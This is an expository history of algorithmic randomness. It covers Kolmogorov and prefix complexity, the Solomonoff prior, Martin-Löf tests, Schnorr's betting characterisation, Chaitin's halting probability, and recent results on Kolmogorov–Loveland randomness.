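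Chaitin's 1966 paper contains a version of this proof. It resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words", a phrase of ten words that seems to define the number. Chaitin later used the paradox to prove a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program can search a formal system's proofs for the first one showing that a particular string has complexity above N, and then print that string. If the system proves only true statements, this leads to the same contradiction for large N. So above some limit the system never proves such a statement, even though almost all sufficiently long strings exceed the limit.

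An algorithm can approach C(x) from above, but it cannot determine whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print x. A file compressor likewise gives only an upper bound, so a file it fails to shorten is not necessarily random.

Kolmogorov saw another disadvantage in that C does not depend on how long a program runs. For some objects, every short program needs a computation "of a thoroughly unreal duration". He planned to study how limiting the running time changes complexity.

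### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's original rule gives probability 2^-n to a string whose shortest description is n bits long. The rule is flawed because probabilities must add up to at most 1, and these have an infinite sum if every binary string can serve as a description. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, each with weight 2^-n, so every length contributes a total weight of 1. Solomonoff tried several repairs, and Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970.

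In Levin's version the universal machine U reads its input one bit at a time and writes output as it goes, without ever erasing any. We feed it the results of fair coin tosses. The Solomonoff prior P(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. As a formula,

P(x) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where |p| is the length of p and the sum runs over every input p that is just long enough to make U print x, perhaps followed by more bits. If the only such inputs are 11 and 010, then P(x) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. None of these inputs is the beginning of another, so the coin tosses can produce at most one of them, and the sum cannot exceed 1.

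A short program contributes more than a long one because the coin is more likely to produce it. If the shortest program for x in this setting has k bits, that program alone gives x a probability of at least 2^-k. Longer programs add little to this. The bounds in *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) imply that, for a string x of n bits, −log₂ P(x) differs from the length of the shortest program by at most a constant multiple of log n. Prediction from the shortest explanation is therefore closely related to prediction from all explanations together.

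Under the prior P, the probability that the next bit is 1 after observing x is P(x1)/P(x). Suppose that x consists of 1,000 zeros. A program that prints zeros forever has the same length however many zeros we have seen, but a program that prints 1,000 zeros and then a one has to encode the number of zeros, which takes at least about ten bits for most numbers of this size. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore at most about 1/1,000, up to a factor that depends on the machine.

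In 1978 Solomonoff proved that for data from any computable probability distribution, the expected squared errors of this method's predictions have a finite sum, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The predictions approach certainty for the digits of π and assign a probability approaching 1/2 to each value of the random bits.

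No computable method can do as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in an argument against Carnap that Sterkenburg presents in simplified form. For any computable predictor, an algorithm can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The argument does not apply to the Solomonoff prior because that prior is only lower semicomputable, so we never know how close an estimate of P(x) is.

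A change of machine affects the prior much as it affects complexity. If r is the prefix that makes U imitate another machine T, the coin tosses have probability 2^-|r| of beginning with r, after which U behaves like T. So P(x) is at least 2^-|r| times the probability that T gives to x. Solomonoff's theorem depends on this inequality. Sterkenburg concludes that the inequality explains the method's success, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds, since one can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length. The theorem therefore does not prove that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

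### No sharp line between random and nonrandom strings

Defining random strings as those that no program can shorten requires a cutoff for how much shortening to tolerate. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty, but the theory gives no reason to choose a cutoff of ten bits over one of eleven.

Complexity changes gradually, with no jump at a natural boundary. If two strings of a million bits differ in one place, a program for the first and the position of the difference are enough to print the second. Twenty bits can specify any position, so the two complexities differ by at most 20 bits plus a constant. If we start with a million zeros and change one bit at a time until we reach an incompressible string, the complexity rises from almost nothing to about a million bits, but never by more than this small amount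 in one step.

The choice of machine makes the division between regular and random strings even less sharp. If the constant relating two machines is 200 bits, one may shorten a particular million-bit string by 150 bits while the other cannot shorten it at all. Kolmogorov accepted in 1968 that there is "no sharp division" between regular and random finite strings. He held that the theory applies to quantities of information so large that the information built into the programming method is negligible, and that applying probability theory to finite objects involves much rougher errors anyway.

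Per Martin-Löf, who had come from Sweden to work with Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964, was less willing to accept the constants. He later recalled that they "cropped up everywhere" and that their arbitrariness annoyed him. This was his main reason for studying infinite sequences instead.

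## 1966 to 1975: tests, betting and incompressibility are proved to agree

Martin-Löf first tried to define random sequences by complexity. A string of n bits has plain complexity at most n plus a constant, so he looked for infinite sequences whose first n bits have complexity within some constant of n, for every n. In early 1965 he discovered that there are none. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* quotes his recollection of telling Kolmogorov this on a train to the Caucasus that March. Kolmogorov liked the result so much that he asked Martin-Löf to present it in Tbilisi on the way back. Martin-Löf then tried statistical tests, and in the year after he left Moscow he found the definition now called Martin-Löf randomness. By 1975 Schnorr, Levin and Chaitin had shown that it agrees with definitions based on betting and, using a new version of complexity, on incompressibility.

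### Why every sequence has compressible beginnings

In *Calibrating Randomness*, Downey, Hirschfeldt and colleagues give Howard Katseff's short argument for Martin-Löf's discovery. It first gives every string its own number by putting a 1 in front of the string and reading the result in binary, so 101 becomes 1101, which is 13.

Suppose a sequence begins with 101 and its next 13 bits are used as a program. A machine can count the bits of this program, write 13 in binary as 1101, drop the leading 1, and print 101 followed by the program. The 13-bit program then produces the first 16 bits of the sequence.

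The same method works for a beginning of any length k. Its number N is at least 2^k, and the N bits that follow it serve as a program for the first N + k bits. This saves k bits, not counting the translation prefix that a universal machine needs. For k = 20, it saves 20 bits in a beginning of one to two million bits. Since k can be as large as we like, every sequence has beginnings that fall short of maximum complexity by more than any given constant. For such a beginning of n bits, the shortfall is about log₂ n.

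Martin-Löf called these dips complexity oscillations. He proved that if f is a computable function and the numbers 2^-f(n) have an infinite sum, then every sequence has infinitely many beginnings whose complexity is below n − f(n), where n is the length of the beginning. The condition holds for f(n) = log₂ n, which gives the infinite sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., but not for f(n) = 2 log₂ n.

### Martin-Löf's tests

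Statisticians reject a hypothesis at level 1/16 if the data fall in a set, fixed in advance, whose probability under the hypothesis is at most 1/16. Martin-Löf uses the number of ones as an example. With twenty tosses of a fair coin, we can reject at this level when there are at most 5 ones or at least 15. These outcomes make up 43,400 of the 1,048,576 strings, or about 4.1 percent. Adding the strings with 6 or 14 ones would raise the share to 11.5 percent, above the limit of 6.25 percent. This test rejects the string of twenty zeros at level 1/16 and at every level down to 2^-19. It does not reject the coin-flip string, which has eleven ones, at any of the levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

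For sequences, Martin-Löf used the same levels but required an algorithm to list the beginnings that lead to rejection. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, …, in which U_m has measure at most 2^-m. A single algorithm takes m and lists strings, and U_m is the set of all sequences that begin with a listed string. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all the sets, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

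The covers given earlier for the sequences whose even-numbered bits are all 0 form such a test. U₁ contains the sequences that begin with 00 or 10, and U₂ contains those that begin with 0000, 0010, 1000 or 1010. In general, U_m contains the sequences that begin with one of the 2^m strings of length 2m that have zeros in the even places, so its measure is 2^-m. Every sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0 lies in all the sets and so fails the test.

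The laws of probability theory also give tests. For example, sequences in which the proportion of ones goes outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 infinitely often fail a test. By a standard bound, the share of strings of length n outside this range is at most 2e^(−0.02n). An algorithm can list all such strings of 1,000 bits or more, and their total measure is at most about two in ten million. Starting at a greater length makes this total as small as we like. *Martin-Löf randomness and Schnorr randomness* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to show that the proportion of ones in a Martin-Löf random sequence tends to 1/2.

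Martin-Löf random sequences also obey the law of the iterated logarithm, which rules out Ville's sequences, where the ones never outnumber the zeros in any initial segment. Martin-Löf random sequences are also collectives in Church's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* explains that applying a computable selection rule and then testing the selected bits amounts to another test of the original sequence. A Martin-Löf random sequence must pass this test, so no computable rule can select a subsequence with the wrong frequency.

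### One test that contains all the others

Martin-Löf proved that a sequence passes all of the infinitely many tests for randomness if it passes one particular test. He began by listing all tests, which is harder than listing all algorithms, because some algorithms list sets that are too large to be tests and there is no general method for identifying them.

Martin-Löf solved this by running every algorithm but restricting what it can add. Before accepting a string for level m, we calculate the measure the level would have with the string included. If this is above 2^-m, we discard the string and everything the algorithm prints afterwards. We can always calculate the measure because each stage involves only finitely many strings. This procedure leaves algorithms that already give tests unchanged and makes the others give tests.

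Let V(e, m) be level m of test number e in this list. The universal test combines them as follows:

U_m = V(1, m+1) ∪ V(2, m+2) ∪ V(3, m+3) ∪ ...

The measure of U_m is at most 2^-(m+1) + 2^-(m+2) + ..., which equals 2^-m, so the sets U_m form a Martin-Löf test. If a sequence fails test 5, for example, it lies in V(5, m+5) for every m, so it lies in every U_m and fails the universal test too.

The non-random sequences are exactly those that fail this one test, so they have measure zero and the random sequences have measure one. Mathematicians often say that "a random sequence" has some property when they mean that the exceptions have measure zero. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* points out that, under Martin-Löf's definition, such a statement is literally true if the exceptions all fail a single test.

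There are many universal tests, because listing the tests in a different order can give a different one. One universal test may stop rejecting a sequence at level 41 and another at level 60, but the difference between the levels is at most a constant that depends only on the two tests. So if one test stops rejecting a sequence at some level, the other does too, and both tests define the same sequences as random.

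### Schnorr's theorem on betting

Martin-Löf lectured on his definition in Erlangen, and the notes circulated in Germany. Schnorr, who had just finished his doctorate and was looking for a new topic, became interested in it. He had not read Ville's book but knew about martingales from other sources. His 1971 book contains the theorem that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no lower semicomputable martingale gains without bound on it. Lower semicomputable means that an algorithm can approximate from below the gambler's capital after each string, but need not give the exact amount.

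To prove this, suppose that a lower semicomputable martingale d starts with capital at most 1 and that its capital is unbounded on a sequence x. Let U_m be the set of sequences on which the capital ever exceeds 2^m. An algorithm can list U_m by printing each string once its approximations to the capital after that string exceed 2^m. By Ville's inequality, the measure of U_m is at most 2^-m, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test. Since the capital on x exceeds every 2^m, x lies in every U_m and is not random.

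For the other direction, suppose that x fails a test U₁, U₂, U₃, … For each m, let d_m(y) be the fraction, under the fair-coin measure, of sequences beginning with the string y that lie in U_m. The function d_m is a martingale because the fraction for y is the average of the fractions for y0 and y1. Its starting capital is the measure of U_m, which is at most 2^-m. Once the gambler has seen a string listed for U_m, every continuation lies in U_m, so the capital is 1 and stays there.

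The gambler plays all these strategies at once, with total capital d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + ⋯. The starting capital is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1. Since x lies in every U_m, each d_m eventually reaches 1 on x and stays there. For any k, the first k strategies are therefore all worth 1 after enough bits, so the total grows without bound. An algorithm can approximate d from below because the fractions only increase as the test lists more strings.

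In the example where every even-numbered bit is 0, the strategy d₂ starts with 1/4. It bets nothing on the odd-numbered bits, doubles its capital at bits 2 and 4, and stops when it reaches 1. The strategy d_m does the same from a starting capital of 2^-m. After 2k bits, the first k strategies are worth 1 each and all the others together are worth 1, so the total is k + 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything at each even position would have 2^k, but the theorem only requires the total to grow without bound, which k + 1 does.

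The combined martingale need not be computable, since there may be no way to compute exactly what fraction of the sequences lies in U_m. Schnorr objected to letting a gambler use such a strategy, and he proposed other definitions that do not allow it.

### The Solomonoff prior as a betting strategy

The Solomonoff prior P gives another way to bet. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin studied this prior in a survey that Kolmogorov had asked for, published in 1970. After a string x of n bits, let the gambler's capital be

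d(x) = 2^n P(x),

which compares the prior's probability for x with the fair coin's. Strictly speaking this is a supermartingale, meaning that the gambler may also throw money away. Some money is lost because the universal machine may print x and then nothing more, so P(x0) and P(x1) can add up to less than P(x). Schnorr proved that his theorem holds for supermartingales too.

Up to a constant factor, this strategy does at least as well on every string as any other lower semicomputable supermartingale. A sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random exactly when the strategy's capital stays bounded on it. Equivalently, there is a constant c such that, for every n, −log₂ P of its first n bits is at least n − c.

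Levin had described this idea to Kolmogorov in a letter written between August 1970 and January 1971, without mentioning gambling. He proposed rejecting the hypothesis that x came from a given probability distribution if that distribution gives x less than 2^-m times the probability that the prior P gives it. He thought this was closer to Kolmogorov's original idea than Martin-Löf's approach was, because −log₂ P(x) is nearly the complexity of x. There was still no criterion in terms of program length.

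### Prefix complexity and Kraft's inequality

Katseff's argument works because a plain program provides its length as well as its bits. A machine given the 13 bits also has their number, 13, which is enough to recover 101. We can remove this extra information by requiring the machine to read its program one bit at a time and determine when to stop from the bits read so far. Then no valid program is the beginning of another. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a universal machine of this kind.

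Under this rule, a program that copies a string must also indicate where the string ends. Twenty in binary is 10100, which has five digits. A program for a string of twenty bits can consist of 111110, then 10100, then the string, making 31 bits. The machine counts five ones before the first 0, reads the next five bits as the number 20, reads twenty more bits, and stops. For a string of n bits, this method takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits. Plain complexity exceeds the length of the string by at most a constant, but prefix complexity can exceed it by more.

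The invariance theorem holds for K with the same proof as before. The new rule also gives us Kraft's inequality. If no string in a set is the beginning of another, and |p| is the length of p, then

Σ 2^-|p| ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all strings p in the set. The reason is the same as for the Solomonoff prior: a series of fair coin tosses can begin with at most one string in the set, so the probabilities 2^-|p| add up to at most 1. For the set 0, 10, 110, 111 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is exactly 1. Plain programs have no such bound.

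We can now measure the sequences with zeros in all the even places in all three ways. For the first 2k bits, a program needs to give only the k odd-numbered bits and say where they end. The table omits the translation prefix from the program's length:

| Bits read | Measure of the test level | Gambler's capital | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^-10 | 2^10 | 19 |
| 100 | 2^-50 | 2^50 | 63 |
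| 1,000 | 2^-500 | 2^500 | 519 |

At 20 bits the program saves only one bit, which even a short translation prefix would cancel. At 1,000 bits it saves 481, and the saving eventually exceeds the length of any given prefix as the number of bits grows.

### The Levin–Schnorr theorem

For a sequence x, write x_n for its first n bits. The Levin–Schnorr theorem states that x is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n,

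K(x_n) ≥ n − c.

Suppose first that there is no such constant. Let U_m be the set of all sequences that have a beginning printed by a program at least m bits shorter than that beginning. An algorithm can list these beginnings by running all programs in rounds. The measure of U_m is the sum of 2^-|y| over the beginnings y that do not extend another one on the list. If p is the shortest program for such a y, then |p| ≤ |y| − m, so 2^-|y| is at most 2^-m times 2^-|p|. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^-|p| add up to at most 1, so U_m has measure at most 2^-m. The sets U_m therefore form a Martin-Löf test, and x fails it because, for every m, some beginning of x has a program at least m bits shorter.

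To prove the other direction, we take a sequence that fails a test and find short programs for its beginnings. The proof uses a converse of Kraft's inequality. Suppose an algorithm lists requests of the form "give string y a program of length d", and the numbers 2^-d for all the requests add up to at most 1. Then some machine meets every request, and none of its programs is the beginning of another.

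This is difficult because we must choose each program before we know the later requests. Suppose the requests are for programs of lengths 2, 3 and 1, in that order. If we choose 00 and then 100, no program of length 1 is left, because 00 begins with 0 and 100 begins with 1. If we choose 010 instead of 100, we can still use 1.

In general, we treat each program as a piece of the interval from 0 to 1, just as the sequences beginning with 000 fill the piece from 0 to 1/8. For a request of length d, we take the smallest free piece of size at least 2^-d and cut the program from its left end. We divide the remainder into pieces of sizes 2^-d, 2^-(d−1) and so on, up to half the size of the original piece. This keeps the sizes of the free pieces all different. If they were all smaller than 2^-d, their total would be less than 2^-d, and the request would bring the sum above 1. We can therefore always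 meet the next request.

Now let x be a sequence that is not random, and take the universal test U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. We can arrange its lists so that no string in a list extends another in the same list. For every m from 1 upwards and every string y listed for U_2m, request a program of length |y| − m. The requests for a given m contribute

Σ 2^-(|y| − m) = 2^m × (measure of U_2m) ≤ 2^m × 2^-2m = 2^-m.

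These bounds sum to at most 1 over all m, so a suitable machine exists. If simulating it on a universal machine takes b extra bits, then K(y) ≤ |y| − m + b. For every m, x lies in U_2m, so it has a beginning that can be shortened by at least m − b bits. So no constant c satisfies the condition, which completes the proof.

Chaitin also proved that K(x_n) − n tends to infinity if x is random. If x is not random, the theorem implies that for every constant c, K(x_n) is less than n − c at some length n. There are therefore no borderline sequences for which K(x_n) always stays within a constant of n. Finite strings are different, because their complexity changes gradually.

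About forty years after Martin-Löf discovered the oscillations, Joseph Miller and Liang Yu found a criterion that uses plain complexity. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when, for every computable function g for which the numbers 2^-g(n) have a finite sum, there is a constant c with

C(x_n) ≥ n − g(n) − c

for all n. If we take g(n) = 2 log₂ n, this means that the complexity of a random sequence's beginnings may dip by about log₂ n, as it must for every sequence, but never by much more than 2 log₂ n. The plain complexity of its beginnings need not even return to within a constant of n infinitely often. Franklin and Porter report that Martin-Löf proved this property sufficient for randomness, but that later work showed it was not necessary.

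### Who proved what

Franklin and Porter credit Levin and Schnorr with independently proving the theorem for prefix complexity, but *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* reports that both men first proved similar theorems for other versions of complexity.

In *The Process Complexity and Effective Random Tests*, presented in 1972, Schnorr required that adding bits to a program may extend its output but never change what it has already printed. He compared this to reading a book from front to back, where the early chapters help the reader find regularities in the later ones. Katseff's machine breaks this rule, because adding one bit to the 13-bit program makes the machine count 14 bits and begin its output with 110 instead of 101.

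A machine that copies its input obeys the rule, so the process complexity of x_n exceeds n by at most a constant. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when the process complexity of x_n stays within some constant of n for all n, which is the result Martin-Löf had wanted from plain complexity.

Levin proved essentially the same result for monotone complexity. This is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the given string, on machines that obey a similar rule. He described the result in another letter to Kolmogorov in the same months of 1970 and 1971, and submitted it for publication in July 1972.

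Levin's dissertation of January 1971, which came out in English under the title *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), contained a form of prefix complexity. It defined this form by the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses prints a given number, while later definitions use the length of a program. The reviewers approved the dissertation, but the council in Novosibirsk rejected it and recorded Levin's "unclear political position", which prevented him from defending one anywhere else in the Soviet Union. A friend advised him to publish while he still could, and between 1973 and 1977 he produced several short papers that omitted many proofs. One of these, in 1974, defined prefix complexity by program length, as did a paper by Gács that year.

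Chaitin arrived at both definitions independently in 1974. He mainly wanted a version of complexity that obeys the laws of Shannon's information theory. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), he stressed that his new definition has "precisely the formal properties of the entropy concept". One advantage is that a machine can run two programs one after the other without being told where the first ends. A pair of strings therefore needs at most a constant number of bits more than the two strings need separately, combined.

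Chaitin's paper contains the first published proof that the two definitions of prefix complexity agree up to a constant. In it, Chaitin also defines a random sequence by the condition K(x_n) ≥ n − c, and reports that Schnorr, one of the paper's referees, had privately told him that this is equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition. The converse of Kraft's inequality is often called the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, but Chaitin credited it to Nicholas Pippenger, and Downey and colleagues report that it appeared earlier in Levin's dissertation.

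### What happens when the machine changes

Let U and V be two universal machines for prefix complexity, and let b be their machine constant. If K_U(x_n) ≥ n − c for every n, then

K_V(x_n) ≥ K_U(x_n) − b ≥ n − (c + b).

So x also satisfies the condition on V, with c + b in place of c. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two machines give the same random sequences. The theorem requires only that some constant exists that does not depend on n, though it may depend on the machine and the sequence.

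The constant c can differ greatly between machines. Suppose that x satisfies the condition on U with c = 3. Let V be the machine that prints the first million bits of x when its program is 1, and runs U on the rest of the program when the first bit is 0. On V, the first million bits of x have complexity 1, so c must be at least 999,999. But x is random on both machines, because every other beginning of x needs exactly one more bit on V than on U.

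Martin-Löf thus got rid of the constants that had annoyed him, but his definition does not determine whether any particular finite string is random. If we replace the first million bits of a random sequence with zeros, the result is still random. An observer who has seen only the first million bits of a sequence therefore cannot tell from the definition whether the sequence is random, whether those bits are all zeros or have no pattern.

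### Chaitin's halting probability

No algorithm can print a random sequence bit by bit, but we can still define one precisely. Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey contains an example that they credit to Martin-Löf. Chaitin's example of 1975 became much better known because it has a simple meaning. If we feed the results of fair coin tosses to a universal machine for prefix complexity, the probability that it halts is

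Ω = Σ 2^-|p|,

where the sum runs over every program p that halts. By Kraft's inequality, Ω is at most 1. It is also lower semicomputable, since running all programs in rounds gives estimates that only increase.

Some numbers defined from halting programs do not have random digits. One is the sum c from the start of this history, which adds 2^-n for every program n that halts. Its nth binary digit is 1 exactly when program n halts, so a gambler can win by betting on 1 at the positions of programs that obviously halt, such as those that stop at once. We can learn whether n programs halt from the first n digits of c, but whether every program of at most n bits halts from the first n digits of Ω.

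The argument is the same as for c. Let a be the number given by the first n digits of Ω, and run all programs in rounds until the total exceeds a. This eventually happens because Ω is irrational. The total is then less than 2^-n below Ω, so no further program of n bits or fewer can halt.

Ω is therefore random. Once we know which programs of at most n bits halt, we can collect their outputs and print the first string that is not among them. This string has prefix complexity greater than n, but a fixed procedure computes it from the first n digits of Ω. If the procedure adds c bits to a program for those digits, the digits must have complexity greater than n − c. This holds for every n, so the digits of Ω satisfy the condition in the Levin–Schnorr theorem.

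The digits of a halting probability depend on the universal machine, and we can choose any finite number of the leading digits. Let U be a universal machine with halting probability Ω. Let V be a machine that halts at once if the first bit of its program is 1, and runs U on the rest if the first bit is 0. The halting probability of V is 1/2 + Ω/2, whose binary digits are a 1 followed by the digits of Ω. If V instead runs forever when the first bit is 1, its halting probability is Ω/2, which puts a 0 before the digits of Ω. Repeating these steps twenty times can give a universal machine whose halting probability begins with twenty zeros, or one whose halting probability begins with 10010011011000111011. The full sequence of digits is random in both cases.

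Cristian Calude and colleagues, and Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman, later proved that a number between 0 and 1 is the halting probability of some universal machine exactly when it is lower semicomputable and its digits are Martin-Löf random. This result describes the set of all such halting probabilities without referring to machines.

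## 1971 to 2026: where the agreement ends

Schnorr proved that betting and statistical tests pick out the same random sequences, but he did not think this justified Martin-Löf's definition, because some of the betting strategies in his theorem are not computable. In 1971 he proposed two definitions that use only computable strategies, and both count more sequences as random. In 1998 Andrei Muchnik, Alexei Semenov and Vladimir Uspensky also let the computable gambler bet on the bits in any order. For 28 years nobody knew whether such gamblers could beat every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved that there are some that no such gambler can beat.

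### Schnorr's objection

A gambler with the strategy d bets on the next bit after a string x by staking half the difference between d(x1) and d(x0). If d is only lower semicomputable, an algorithm gives rising estimates of both amounts but no upper bound on either. After a day of computing, the estimates might be 1.2 for d(x1) and 0.9 for d(x0), which suggests a small bet on 1. If the estimate for d(x0) reaches 2 the next day and the other stays at 1.2, the gambler should have bet on 0. Somebody who has to bet before seeing the bit cannot follow this strategy, so a sequence may count as non-random because of a pattern that nobody could exploit. Franklin and Porter report that Schnorr asked why a definition should require approximations from below rather than from above.

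Schnorr also objected to counting every unbounded gain as a win. In a passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, he argued that if a bettor's capital grows too slowly for computable methods to detect, the sequence behaves as if it had passed the test. In his view, a statistical property has physical meaning only if computable methods can reveal its failure.

His two definitions answer these objections in turn:

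- A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale gains without bound on it.
- A sequence is Schnorr random if no computable martingale gains without bound on it at a computable rate. In other words, there is no computable martingale d and no computable, non-decreasing, unbounded function h such that the capital after n bits is at least h(n) for infinitely many n.

The function h may grow very slowly. It could be the number of digits in the number of digits of n, which is only 1 when n is a million. But some gains are too slow for any computable h. Let B(k) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. B eventually exceeds every computable function g, because a program that contains the number k and runs for g(k) steps needs far fewer than k bits when k is large. If a gambler's capital first exceeds k only after B(k) bits, it grows without bound, but no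 suitable h exists.

Schnorr found an equivalent definition that uses only those Martin-Löf tests U₁, U₂, U₃, … for which an algorithm can compute the measure of each U_m to any accuracy. The test for sequences with zeros in all the even places qualifies because U_m has measure exactly 2^-m, so these sequences are not Schnorr random. Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths later found an equivalent definition in terms of complexity, which requires K_M(x_n) ≥ n − c for every prefix machine M whose halting probability is computable, with a constant c that may depend on M.

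Schnorr randomness has no universal test. It is also too weak to exclude some sequences that are not collectives in Church's sense, as Yongge Wang showed in 1996. A computable selection rule can pick out a subsequence of such a sequence with the wrong frequency of ones, which von Mises's definition of randomness did not allow.

Zaffora Blando adds that Schnorr's reasoning can be taken further than he took it. A computable gambler who wins at a computable rate may still need longer than anyone could wait, so a concern for what people can observe might lead to limiting the gambler's running time as well. This is a good reply to the complaint about slow growth, but it is less effective against the complaint about lower semicomputable strategies, because a gambler who cannot calculate the stake cannot bet, however long the game lasts.

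### An ordered list of definitions

Some definitions are stricter than Martin-Löf's. A sequence is 2-random if it passes every Martin-Löf test even when the algorithm that lists the test can look up whether any given program halts. Chaitin's Ω is not 2-random, because an algorithm that can look this up can compute Ω's digits. For one fraction after another, it checks whether a program that adds up the halting probabilities ever reaches a total above that fraction.

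2-randomness can also be defined using plain complexity. André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn, and independently Joseph Miller, proved that a sequence is 2-random exactly when there is a constant c such that C(x_n) ≥ n − c for infinitely many n. Martin-Löf had earlier proved that this condition is sufficient for randomness.

From strictest to weakest, the order is:

1. 2-random
2. Martin-Löf random
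3. Computably random
4. Schnorr random

Every sequence that meets one of these definitions also meets those below it, but the converse never holds. Almost every sequence is 2-random, so the definitions disagree only on a set of measure zero. Nies, Stephan and Terwijn also showed that if a sequence is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, an algorithm that can read it can compute a function that, like B, eventually exceeds every computable function. The last three definitions therefore agree on every sequence that does not let an algorithm compute such a function.

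### Choosing the order of the bits

Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky introduced a game in which a gambler chooses an unread position in a sequence, bets part of their capital on its bit, sees the bit, and uses everything seen so far to choose the next position and bet. The gambler may also read a bit without betting. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random if no computable strategy for this game makes the gambler's capital grow without bound on it.

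This definition lies between Martin-Löf randomness and computable randomness. Reading from left to right is one of the permitted orders, so every Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence is computably random. Fair coin tosses remain fair in whatever order we read them, so the first half of the proof of Schnorr's theorem, which turns a gambler's gains into a Martin-Löf test, still works. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is therefore Kolmogorov–Loveland random.

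According to Zaffora Blando, the new game was meant to rebut Schnorr. If Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness had turned out to equal Martin-Löf randomness, every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test could be beaten by some gambler who can compute every stake. The definition that Schnorr thought insufficiently computable would then have had a fully computable form, though his point about slow growth would have remained. Franklin and Porter record a conjecture that the two notions are equal.

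There was some evidence for the conjecture. Muchnik and his colleagues showed that a gambler who chooses the order in which to bet on the bits can win whenever the initial segments of a sequence all fall short of randomness by more than some computable, unbounded function of their length. A counterexample would have to be compressible in a less regular way.

Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is easily confused with Kolmogorov–Loveland stochasticity, an older notion based on selection rules. Kolmogorov in 1963 and Donald Loveland in 1966 allowed a rule for selecting bits to examine them in any order. A sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic if the proportion of ones tends to 1/2 in every infinite subsequence selected by a computable rule of this kind. The order matters here too, since Loveland found a sequence that meets this condition for every computable left-to-right rule but fails it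 for one of them after a computable rearrangement of its bits.

Vitányi calls the stochastic sequences "Kolmogorov-Loveland random" and cites a proof, published in 1989, that some of them are not Martin-Löf random. That proof did not settle the question about gamblers, who can detect more patterns than selection rules can because they can vary their stakes.

### Splitting a sequence in two

In 2006 Wolfgang Merkle and colleagues came close to proving the conjecture. They proved that if a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence is split by a computable rule into two infinite subsequences, such as its odd-numbered and even-numbered bits, at least one of the two is Martin-Löf random.

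The reason is that a gambler can use each half to decide how long to wait for the other. Let y and z be the two halves, and suppose neither is Martin-Löf random. Then both lie in every level U_m of a universal test, so an algorithm that lists U_m eventually prints a beginning of y and a beginning of z. Suppose it prints the beginning of z first for infinitely many m. The gambler reads y without betting until a beginning of y appears on the list, and then stops the list. The stopped list is finite, so the gambler can calculate its measure exactly and bet that z begins with one of the strings on it.

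As in the proof of Schnorr's theorem, the gambler follows strategies for all levels at once, with a starting capital of at most 2^-m for level m. Every level at which z comes first eventually contributes 1, so the total grows without bound if there are infinitely many such levels. If there are only finitely many, then y comes first at infinitely many levels, and a gambler who swaps the roles of the two halves wins.

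A computable gambler betting against a single sequence that is not Martin-Löf random cannot tell when to stop the list. If the gambler stops too early, the string that matters is missing. If the gambler reads more of the sequence while waiting for that string, it can no longer bet on the bits it has read. Any counterexample to the conjecture would also need a Martin-Löf random half, however we split it.

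### Two gamblers and a new encoding

Petrović (2022) showed in *Betting strategies with bounded splits* that two gamblers who choose the order of their bets cannot between them beat every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random, if both keep within certain limits on how many positions they bet on. In October 2026, Petrović proved in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* that two computable gamblers are enough to beat every such sequence if we first re-encode it.

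The encoding places the bits of a sequence x along a branching path. The first bit of x goes in position 1. The second goes in position 2 if the first was 0 and in position 3 if it was 1. The third goes in one of the positions 4 to 7, depending on the first two, and so on. The coin-flip string from the start of this history begins 1001, and its first four bits go in positions 1, 3, 5 and 9. The positions off the path can hold any bits, so x has many encodings. To recover x from any encoding, we start at position 1 and use the bits read so far to find the next position.

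Petrović describes two computable gamblers such that, if x is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of them gains without bound on each encoding of x. They play in stages, and both have read the same bits at the start of each stage. An algorithm lists continuations of those bits on which the capital of a universal lower semicomputable strategy becomes very large. These strings have a small total measure, and if x is not Martin-Löf random, at least one of them is a prefix of x.

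The richer gambler skips the next bit on the path. For each string on the list, the gambler assumes the skipped bit has the value given by the string and reads the positions that would follow. If all the bits there match the string, the gambler goes back and bets half the capital that the skipped bit has that value. Winning this bet multiplies the capital by 3/2.

If the bet loses, the path went the other way, but the positions off the path contain a pattern from the list, which was unlikely. The poorer gambler has followed the path and has not read those positions. When x later reaches a listed string on its own branch, the poorer gambler bets that an earlier pattern from the list appears on the abandoned branch. The odds are long enough that winning leaves this gambler with at least 3/2 of what the richer one had at the start of the stage.

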